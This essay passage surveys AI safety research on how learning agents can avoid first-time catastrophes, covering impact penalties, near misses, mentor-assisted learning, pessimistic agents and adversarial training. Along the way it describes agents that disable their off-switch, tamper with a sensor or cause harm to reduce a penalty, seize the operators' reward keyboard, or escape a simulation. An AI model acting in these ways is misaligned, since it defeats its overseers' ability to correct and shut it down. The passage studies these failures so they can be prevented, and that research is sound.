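A small gridworld shows how the measure works. A robot moves around a walled room of four by four tiles, with a box on one of the four central tiles. The robot can push the box but not pull it. While the box is in the centre, the robot can get behind it on any side, so it can push the box to any of the 16 tiles. Once the box touches a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, which leaves four possible tiles. If the box reaches a corner, the robot can no longer move it.

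| Where the box ends up | Tiles it can still reach | Penalty if only a return to the start counts | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another central tile | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| In a corner | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

Suppose the robot has to move the box to get past and can only push it against a wall or into a corner. The corner route is quicker and earns 10 points, while the wall route earns 9.5. With β at 4, the corner route wins by 6 points to 5.5 under the simpler penalty, which penalizes both outcomes equally. With relative reachability, the wall route wins by 6.5 to 6.25. Krakovna and colleagues found the same weakness in a similar gridworld, where the simpler penalty did not stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner. The simpler penalty would also penalize breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

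The choice of baseline can create new problems. An agent that compares the world with how it started has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, even one it would not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted avoids this mistake but led to another. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, because it would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and simulating what would follow in each case, avoided both mistakes.

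*Attainable utility preservation* is a related method that asks what the agent could still achieve, instead of which states it could reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and measure how much an action would change its ability to pursue each one:

penalty = sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing)

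Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect from pursuing goal i from then on, "nothing" means waiting for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each of three extra goals is worth 10 if the agent waits. An action would lower one to 4, leave another at 10 and raise the last to 13. The sizes of these changes add up to 9, and the original values add up to 30. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 9 ÷ 30, or about 0.2 points.

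The goals can be random, and five were enough to make the agents careful, because many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine in a factory, for example, makes it harder to produce almost any product. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that resists being switched off becomes better able to pursue its goals, which its designers would not want to reward.

But the version that could not plan ahead disabled its off-switch anyway. In this gridworld, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose one extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 point a step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes this goal worth 250. Waiting makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore registers a change of only 1, even though disabling the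 switch determines whether the agent stays on. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps of doing nothing, so that the penalty reflects the effect of shutting down.

Completing the task can also trigger the penalty. Reaching the goal ended each run, after which the agent could not pursue anything else, so with λ above 1 it never finished the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that the original method gives designers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety and no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. The method also requires learning the best way to pursue every extra goal.

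That last requirement matters most for avoiding a first catastrophe. To learn what it could still achieve, the agent without a planner explored randomly for 4,000 runs, during which it could make every mistake in the gridworld. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a measure, learned from experience, that rises when a change is hard to undo and stays level when it is easy to undo. An agent would still need experience or a model of similar changes to recognize that stepping into lava is irreversible. Using the loss of options as a signal can therefore replace a list of forbidden outcomes, but the agent must still know what leads to them.

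### Near misses

A near miss is the proxy signal that most resembles the catastrophe itself. If a robot slips at the edge of the lava and a loose rock happens to stop it, the robot learns nearly everything that falling in could have taught it, provided it treats the slip as a warning.

People often do not treat near misses as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. In one of these, a task with a risk of wheel damage, both groups received the same failure data, but only one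 also read a paragraph about near misses. The near misses seem to have made the danger feel smaller without necessarily changing people's estimates of its probability.

Professionals make similar judgements about their own field. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about flights that took off in doubtful weather. The pilots treated close calls much like flights that went smoothly, although luck may play a far larger part when a close call ends well.

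The details of a near miss affect how people interpret it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told people about an approaching hurricane. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing. Hearing about obvious damage in the earlier storm removed this effect. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people can see the same event as a disaster they avoided or as one that almost happened.

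These experiments used imagined storms, and real storms may have less effect. Dillon also describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, when people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran threatened it later that year. The unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on people's decisions about Fran.

Near misses could be very useful to a machine. The delivery robot in the first section had a 1% chance of destruction on each trip, and needed 300 trips to establish that its risk was no higher. Suppose that for every fatal shove in the crowd there are ten that leave the robot standing. In 20 trips it can expect about two of these near misses. Dividing that rate by ten gives a rough estimate of its risk, about 1% per trip, and the robot has an 82% chance of surviving all 20 trips.

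However, the robot could not discover the ratio of ten to one by itself, because it would have to survive catastrophes to count them. As with the falls that the harness caught, somebody would also have to mark each near miss as dangerous, or the robot might learn that near misses are harmless. A robot trained this way could start learning before any catastrophe had happened, unlike the fear model of Lipton and colleagues.

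### When the signal fails

Some catastrophes give no sign that a learner can detect and survive. A crust of cooled rock can block much of the heat from the lava below until the crust breaks under a robot's weight. The robot's thermometer would also read normally beside deep water. In both cases the robot would have no more reason to stop than on solid ground, and if it had learned to rely on the thermometer, a cool reading might make it less cautious.

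A reliable cue can also lose its meaning in a new setting. If the robot moves from the volcano to a bakery, heat becomes a normal part of the job, and a fixed penalty for heat would keep it away from the ovens it is supposed to load. Pain can mislead people similarly. Mahajan and colleagues discuss the idea that some people with chronic pain avoid moving because movement once hurt, so they never find out that moving could relieve the pain. The robot's mistake would be more serious if it learned to ignore heat in the bakery and then moved to the volcano. Treating unfamiliar surroundings as a possible danger in themselves would give it some protection.

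The most awkward failure arises because an agent penalized for a signal learns to reduce the signal by whatever means work. The agent that put the vase back on the belt reduced its penalty by causing the damage the penalty was meant to prevent. In the 2025 experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, the agent that feared single pictures could likewise reduce its penalty by dying early.

A designer can remove this incentive by making death lose more points than the fear ever could. But the robot with the thermometer would still usually gain by wrapping it in foil. If the alarm sounds when the probability of falling in is 0.001, silencing it saves the robot an unnecessary detour 999 times out of 1,000. Trial and error would reinforce the habit each of those times, and the remaining time the robot would fall in. The designer therefore has to put the sensor out of the robot's reach before learning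 begins.

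## Caution toward the unfamiliar and asking for help

A rat usually eats only a little of an unfamiliar food, then eats more next time if it doesn't fall ill. Wild rats also tend to avoid a new object on a familiar path, sometimes for days, which is one reason they are hard to trap. This caution requires a rat to remember what it has met before, but not to know which poisons and traps exist, so it can protect the rat even from a newly invented poison.

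But nibbling is still trial and error, and it is safe only because a small dose of most poisons makes a rat ill without killing it. Some dangers, such as a robot falling off a cliff, can't be tried in small doses. An artificial agent that meets something new can instead ask a mentor what to do. Researchers have proved theorems about how well a learner can do without a mentor, and how often a learner with one has to ask.

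### Measuring regret

These theorems judge a learner by its regret, which can compare it with a mentor as well as with the best possible policy:

regret = total reward of the comparison policy − total reward of the learner

A learner with a regret of 1,000 points after 10,000 steps has lost 0.1 points per step. If its regret is 10,000 after a million steps, the average loss has fallen to 0.01. Researchers call regret sublinear when the average shrinks towards zero, even though the total keeps growing. That is a sensible goal if mistakes only lose points, but a growing total can include any number of fatal accidents, so for catastrophes the total itself has to shrink towards zero.

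A learner's regret also depends on where the comparison policy starts. If both start in the same state on the first day, a learner that falls into an inescapable pit that day has a regret that grows forever. A weaker standard, called asymptotic optimality, requires only that the learner eventually does as well as any policy could from the learner's current state. A learner at the bottom of the pit meets this standard because no policy could do better from there.

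### An agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that if a learner has to meet even this forgiving standard in every world that a computer could simulate, it ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button ten times and gained nothing. One possible world matches everything it has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever once the button is pressed an eleventh time. If the agent never presses the button again, it will do badly in that world forever and so fail the standard. It therefore has to press an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on without end. The argument also applies to longer sequences of actions, such as driving ten metres towards a canal, as long as the agent keeps getting the chance to carry them out.

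If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the attempts add up, as the delivery robot's did. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to destroy itself, for example because someone locks it in an empty room. The paper calls such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that lost every means of destroying itself would also lose most of its other abilities.

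The proof assumes that the real world does not offer nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent already receiving that much would have no reason to try anything else. But the result holds without this assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time.

One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and could never find out. To stay alive, a learner has to accept this kind of uncertainty.

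AIXI, the idealized learner from earlier sections, can stop exploring for good. In the paper's example, one action always gives half a point. Another gives nothing until some unknown day and one point every day from then on, or it may never give anything. The agent initially believes there is a one in two chance that the uncertain action will never give a reward, and it values each day's reward at 90% of the previous day's. On the first day, there is a one in four chance that the uncertain action already gives a point. Trying it is worth about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for staying with the safe action. If the agent tries it on day 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. This may be a mistake, since the action could start giving points on day 101, but stopping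 is reasonable given what the agent knows.

The same paper describes an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor explore for it. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since the mentor may never try the red button, but Mentee can meet it without pressing the button.

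### A learner that asks too rarely

Mentee's guarantee concerns the distant future, but a robot also has to survive until then. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measured survival directly. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people can observe whether a crash happened but not how probable it was.

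Plaut and colleagues began by proving that if an agent asks its mentor for help on an ever smaller share of steps as its working life gets longer, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the agent almost certainly does not survive where the mentor certainly would.

To see why, imagine a robot that has to steer left or right in a million situations, each described by a random number between 0 and 1. This range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which direction is perfectly safe. The other direction carries a chance of disaster that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle.

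Suppose the robot asks its mentor 1,000 times. From each answer it learns the safe direction in one section and nothing about the others, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and steers the wrong way about 450,000 times. Each wrong turn carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − 1/40,000)⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 77,000. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With too many sections, each would be so narrow that even the wrong direction would be almost harmless.

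### When asking is enough

The robot fails because the safe direction can change from one section to the next without any pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family includes every possible combination of answers. For example, policies of the form "stop if the water is closer than d metres" have a VC dimension of 1. At any single distance, some of them stop and others drive on, but none stops at five metres and drives on at two. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000. A finite VC dimension is enough for the proof only if situations don't cluster too tightly around the difficult cases. This condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity,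 is finite.

The agent must also be able to carry over what it learns to similar situations, which the paper calls local generalization. Suppose that the agent is in situation x and the mentor has shown it what to do in a similar situation, x′. Copying that action must then satisfy

|survival with the mentor's action for x − survival with the mentor's action for x′| ≤ k × distance between x and x′

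where both actions are taken in x and k is a fixed number. If k is 0.01 per metre and the mentor drove on at three metres from the water, a robot that drives on at 2.8 metres adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the mentor's risk. Without this assumption a single wrong action could be fatal however familiar the situation looked, and Plaut and colleagues prove that even a simple family of policies would not then be enough.

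Their algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies, all with equal weight. At each step it works like this:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor whatever the situation. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
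3. It searches its memory for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none within a set distance, it asks the mentor.
4. If it does find one, it takes the proposed action.

Learning which candidates match the mentor keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of steps increases, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero. Total regret can fall over a longer run because the designer chooses the distance in step 3 to suit the planned number of steps, which makes an agent with a longer run more cautious from the beginning.

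In this model the agent only has to survive, and its performance is compared with the mentor's in the same situations. A delivery robot also has to deliver things, and a wrong turn can take it somewhere the mentor would never have gone. Plaut and colleagues extended the result to this case in their 2025 work on irreversible dynamics. They split regret into the reward an agent loses by getting into worse situations than the mentor would have, and the reward it loses by acting worse than the mentor in the situations it meets. Under their assumptions, an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both losses small. For example, if an agent's total chance of straying from where the mentor would have gone is 1%, straying loses it only about 1% of the available reward on average, even if it earns nothing afterward.

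Kosoy had proved a related result in 2019 for worlds with a limited number of situations, where the learner has a limited list of hypotheses about how the world and the advisor behave. The advisor, Kosoy's word for the mentor, never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The learner regularly picks one hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the policy that would be best if it were true. Before each action, the learner checks the other hypotheses it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action here, the learner lets the advisor choose.

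With the two doors from the first section, the learner would let the advisor go first to find out which door is safe. It can also become much better than the advisor. For example, an advisor who chooses at random among ten safe routes gives the learner enough information to find the fastest. However, to keep its list of hypotheses manageable, the learner drops any whose probability falls below a chosen level. It has a small chance of dropping the true one, after which the algorithm no longer guarantees that it will avoid traps.

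### Why being unsure does not keep a robot off the lava

An agent may also be unsure about what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well in tests on ground with only dirt and grass. The robot then comes across lava, which she forgot to account for.

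Their method treats the reward function as evidence about the designer's goal instead of as the goal itself. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

probability of writing reward r, if the true goal is w ∝ exp(β × score under w of a robot that follows r in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Because the tests contained no lava, a designer who hates lava and one who loves it would have had equal reason to write this reward function. The robot can therefore work out that it does not know how much lava matters.

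Being unsure whether lava is harmful does not by itself make a robot avoid it. Suppose the robot thinks a lava tile is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, and going around the tile loses half a point. The average value of the lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes its average reward drives straight across, just as it would if it were certain the lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst value it considered possible. In this example that value is −10, so the robot would take the detour.

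In a simulated world with lava on 5% of the ground, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It still avoided lava when it had no lava detector and saw each tile only as a list of 50 numbers. Every version did worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

A robot that plans for the worst also needs a reference point, since a reward is only good or bad compared with something else. The robots did best when they compared each tile with the average ground in the tests, which treats familiar ground as normal. The same caution would keep a robot away from something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold.

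### Planning for the worst believable world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied worst-case planning to a learner that is unsure how the world works. The learner assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about what it will observe and what rewards it will get. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

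Suppose an agent could keep to a familiar path or cross a new bridge, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Belief | Reward on the path | Reward on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The bridge sways but holds | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The bridge collapses | 5% | 0.6 | 0 |

With β at 0.9, the agent has to consider only the first two models. The worst result on the bridge is then 0.8, so the agent crosses. With β at 0.98, it also has to consider a collapse, so it stays on the path.

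An agent this pessimistic would explore very little, so it also has a mentor. At each step it picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do. It hands over control if the mentor's result beats its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if its worst case is zero whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over falls to zero.

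Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any event from a very wide class, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two worlds, so the agent's belief in the second relative to the first stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always has to consider the second world. Causing the event there would lead to zero reward, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

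The dogmatic prior that kept AIXI obeying an arbitrary policy relied on the same kind of twin, but someone had given that one absurd fear an enormous weight. Here, every event that a program can recognize within set limits of time and memory gets a twin, and the agent stops worrying about an event once it has happened and rewards have continued.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true world starts with a share w of the agent's belief, and the twin is c times as probable, the chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

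(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, β has to be 0.9999999 to keep this limit at 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent's belief in the true world grows. If w rises to one half, a β of 0.99995 is enough.

The agent can improve on its mentor's choices rather than simply copy them. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point. Both actions have precedents, so the agent is free to prefer the better one, and in the long run it chooses that action more than half the time.

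The forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) explains how pessimism could stop an agent from misunderstanding its goal. An agent might think its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or only on which keys they press on a certain keyboard. If it believed only the keyboard theory, it might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent has to consider both theories, and under the first, seizing the keyboard would lower its reward by making the operators very unsatisfied.

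### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. The agent maximizes its average expected reward, as the robot that drove over the lava did. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L, where L is a large number, is also possible. Like an employee with an excellent salary considering a new venture, it sees little to gain and a great deal to lose.

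If the agent's best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the value rises again. Suppose that L is 100 and that a new plan leads at once to −100 forever with probability p, and otherwise to a reward of 1 forever. Its value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

This reaches −1 when p is 2/101, or about 2%. At that point the mentor takes over if the agent has no better plan. If the agent can also continue a familiar job worth 0.8, it will prefer the job when p is above about 0.2%, and the mentor does not need to step in. Without the imagined loss, the worst outcome would be 0, and the agent would risk the new plan for any p below 20%.

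The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often but for longer each time, to learn from what the mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen proved two main results about this agent. The first is that the number of steps at which some mentor would do noticeably better than the agent grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 of the first million steps, or 1%, and the share keeps shrinking.

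The safety result depends on how simple an event is to describe. If the shortest program that can recognize the event has K bits, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent will never cause the event before a mentor does. The agent's prior gives every possible program some weight, and more weight to shorter ones. It therefore always includes worlds in which the first occurrence of the event leads to −L forever. A short program for recognizing the event gives these worlds enough weight that, multiplied by L, they pull the expected value down to −1.

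Each extra bit doubles the L that this guarantee requires. Even if C were zero, an event that takes 100 bits to recognize would need an L of about 10³⁰, and a program that could recognize a death from a robot's camera images would be far longer than 100 bits. A larger L also weakens the guarantees about performance. The expected number of steps on which low confidence makes the agent hand over is at most

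L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1 ÷ w)

where γ is the discount on future rewards and w is the agent's initial belief in the true world. With L at 100, γ at 0.99 and w at 0.001, this is about 69,000 steps over the agent's whole life. With L at 10³⁰ it is about 10³³, which no agent will live to see. The two theorems are therefore hard to use together for any event that is complicated to describe, although the agent might do much better in practice than these limits suggest.

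### Whether the agent ever stops asking

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented on michaelcohen's post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless. Cohen had raised a similar doubt. The theorems show that deferral eventually becomes rare, but this can take a very long time.

In the 2025 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the limit on the share of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each situation. Leaving out constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 3% for a robot that needs only one number and about 53% for one that needs ten. Lowering the second limit to 10% would take 10²² steps. A camera image contains millions of numbers, though a good summary might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues suggest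 giving the agent a large set of recorded demonstrations at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask about every region of the space of situations. Frequent questions are also less of a problem where a person is present anyway, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot.

Caution also rules out some good outcomes. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent may be unable to achieve something that no mentor can, because that achievement would be as unprecedented as a disaster. A more adventurous mentor would help only if someone could establish that that mentor was safe.

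### A mentor who does not know either

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor has a 60% chance of surviving the job, so does an agent with no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to attempt an application for which no safe mentor exists.

However, a mentor does not have to recognize every danger, only do something safe when asked. The overseer who trained the Blocker in Atari games, by contrast, had to notice that an action was catastrophic before it happened. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and strange that a person would never carry them out, even without knowing that they were dangerous. A pilot who doesn't know what flipping twelve particular switches in a particular order would do is still unlikely to flip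 them that way.

This protection is weakest in situations that are also new to the mentor, and an agent often asks for help in those situations. The agent's earlier choices may have brought it there. A driver who would never have driven onto thin ice may not know how to get a car off it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that mentors inherit the results of the agent's past actions, and that researchers need to study how safe a mentor can be in that position. Their agent might also have built a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

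### Dangers that look familiar

An agent that asks for help only with unfamiliar things will not ask about a danger that looks familiar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, an agent that compares spots by size will treat them as nearly the same and may copy the wrong decision. A better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need the whole description, but it needs a way to measure how far a new case is from the old ones, and the guarantee assumes that this measurement is perfect. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an unsolved problem.

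Pessimism about world-models doesn't require a distance, but it has a similar limit. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers events that a program could recognize from what the agent has observed and done. If a crust over lava gives the same camera and thermometer readings as solid rock, the agent can't tell that stepping onto it is unprecedented. The rat has the same problem with a slow poison in its usual food, which it eats without hesitation because the food is familiar.

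### Agents that nobody can compute

A rat can follow its rule with a brain the size of a grape, but no computer could run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because its prior includes every world that a program could describe. Cohen and Hutter's agent can restrict itself to programs with limited time and memory, but it is practical only if the set of world-models is very simple. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm doesn't reason about worlds in this way, but it needs a list of candidate policies. For a family of policies with a VC dimension of 5 and an accuracy of 1%, their upper limit on the list's length is 4,100⁵, or more than 10¹⁸.

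The designers of these agents hope that a method that needs less computation will behave similarly. Ebtekar and Cohen cite research suggesting that large neural networks work well partly because they are biased toward simple explanations, as the ideal prior is, so a network might learn to be pessimistic in the same way. They add that experiments will have to show whether any value of L makes an agent both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks. In a forum post, Cohen suggests training an adversary to replace the search through world-models. Given the agent's plan, the adversary would look for a simple account of the world that fits everything observed so far but in which the plan goes badly wrong.

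## Training on simulated catastrophes

The adversary that Cohen suggested would invent disasters to check an agent's plan. A learner could also practise on invented disasters and correct its policy after each one, as a pilot does in a flight simulator.

### Rehearsal in the brain

Animals may mentally rehearse some dangers. A rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in sequence. When it pauses or rests, they sometimes repeat the sequence much faster, which neuroscientists call replay.

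*The content of hippocampal "replay"*, a review of such recordings, describes a 2017 experiment by Wu and colleagues. Rats explored a straight track and then received two mild shocks at one end. When they explored it again, they stopped before the shock zone and turned back. Just before they turned, their place cells fired in the order of a path leading into the zone. The review suggests that the replay helped the rats predict what would happen if they kept going.

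These rats had felt the shocks, so the replay may only have brought back a memory. But place cells can represent a route that a rat has never taken. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues let rats watch food arrive in a part of their surroundings that they had not visited. While the rats rested, their place cells fired in sequences that matched paths through that part, but not through a similar part without food. However, the rats had seen both the place and the food, and the experiment involved no danger.

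Dreams could be a more elaborate rehearsal. Revonsuo (2000), in *The reinterpretation of dreams*, proposed that the biological function of dreaming is to simulate threats and practise avoiding them. Life was short and dangerous for early humans, so even a little practice could have helped them survive. To test the theory, Revonsuo and Valli (2000) rated 592 dreams from 52 people. Threats were more frequent and severe in the dreams than in waking life. Most targeted the dreamer, who tended to respond with a suitable defence.

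Other researchers found much less support when they compared people in a high-crime area of South Africa with people in Wales. The South Africans had more often faced a recent threat to their lives, but reported fewer threatening dreams. Fewer than 20% of all the dreams contained a realistic threat to survival, and the dreamer escaped in fewer than 2%. Supporters reply that traumatized children in war zones dream about more threats, and that modern life may be too safe to trigger many such dreams. But the second point does not explain why the South Africans had fewer threatening dreams than the Welsh.

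Even if dreams are full of threats, they may not improve anyone's defences. Brandão, Scott and colleagues (2026) looked for an improvement using a shooting game in *Dream content and slow waves benefit prey against predator*. In each pair of players, an armed predator hunted an unarmed prey for 45 minutes. Both then had a chance to nap before playing again in the same roles. Among the ten prey players who reported dreams, those who dreamed more about the game improved more, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The six predators who dreamed showed no such pattern. But ten people is a very small sample, and players who were absorbed in the game might both dream about it more and improve more. The prey had also already been hunted for 45 minutes before the nap, so the experiment doesn't show that dreams can prepare anyone for a danger they have never met.

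### Learning with catastrophes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a way for machines to practise, which he called learning with catastrophes. The agent works in episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle, which might be a human engineer, can examine any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic.

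The oracle can also judge invented transcripts. One might record that a delivery robot's camera showed wet stones sloping down to a canal and that the robot sped up. An engineer can mark this as catastrophic without it ever having happened, so training can begin before the robot's first real trip. Once the robot is working, it has no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

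Christiano assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever happens in the world. The oracle therefore has to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. If it counted a lorry crushing a parked robot as the robot's failure, the assumption would be false, because no policy can prevent every such accident. The assumption is also easier to satisfy for a robot that can safely stop than for a car on a motorway.

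If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, training would be simple:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again.
3. When no environment produces a catastrophe, let the agent work for real.

This process ends, because a competent learner eventually stops making catastrophic mistakes, but the search takes far too long. If a robot could see any of ten things at each of 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ sequences to try. Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years.

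Christiano therefore suggested replacing the search with an adversary, a second learner that controls the simulated environment. The adversary earns a point when it leads the agent into a catastrophe and loses one when it doesn't. The agent trains on every catastrophe the adversary finds, and is deployed only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. It works only if the adversary exposes the agent's mistakes at least as reliably as real-world use would.

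A human oracle can fail too, because an advanced AI system might do something disastrous that looks harmless to a person. Christiano suggested having other AI systems help the oracle, so that together they are more capable than the system they are judging.

### How many practice failures a learner needs

*Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, estimates how much practice such a learner would need. It treats the choice of a policy as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The learner has K policies to choose from. In a practice phase, it can try them on simulated situations, where catastrophes do no damage. Then it has to commit to one. The payoff in each situation is

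payoff = reward − C ÷ τ

where C is the risk of catastrophe and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe subtracts a million points. Suppose that the learner practises on situations as often as they occur in real life. The number of trials it needs is then roughly proportional to

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) ÷ ε²

Here b is the largest possible reward, ε is how far the chosen policy may fall short of the best one, and δ is the acceptable probability of missing that target. If b is 1 and τ is one in a million, the squared term is about 10¹². The number is so large because the learner may have to wait a very long time for a rare danger to occur.

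The learner can do much better if it has a rough idea of where each policy would fail. Suppose that 5% of the catastrophes a policy would cause involve ice. If the learner's guess gives ice at least 0.05%, it is within a factor of 100 of the truth. The post calls this factor a and assumes that the guess is within it for every dangerous situation and every policy. If the learner draws practice situations from its guess, and the calculation limits how much any one result can count, the squared term becomes

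(b + a(ε + b))²

When a is 100 and ε is 0.1, this is about 12,000, so the learner needs about 80 million times fewer trials. The formula also no longer includes the risk tolerance τ, so a worse catastrophe no longer requires more practice.

But if the guess leaves ice out completely, no value of *a* is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that finding a good enough guess for every policy may be very difficult. It adds that an AI system that can escape its simulation could turn simulated failures into real ones.

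The idea also extends to a learner that decides at each step whether to test an action safely or use it for real. Over T steps, both its regret and its number of tests are at most roughly proportional to T^(5/6). Ignoring constant factors, that is at most about 100,000 tests in a million steps. This learner also needs rough overestimates, in advance, of how often it should test each action.

### Counting rare events correctly

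Practising on rare dangers can give a misleading impression of how common they are. Suppose that thick fog hides the edge of a canal on one delivery trip in a million. A designer puts the fog into one simulated trip in a hundred, so that the robot meets it often enough to learn from it. To work out the real risk, the designer has to give each foggy trip less weight. This method is called importance sampling, and the weight is

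weight = real probability ÷ probability in the simulator

For the fog, this is 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

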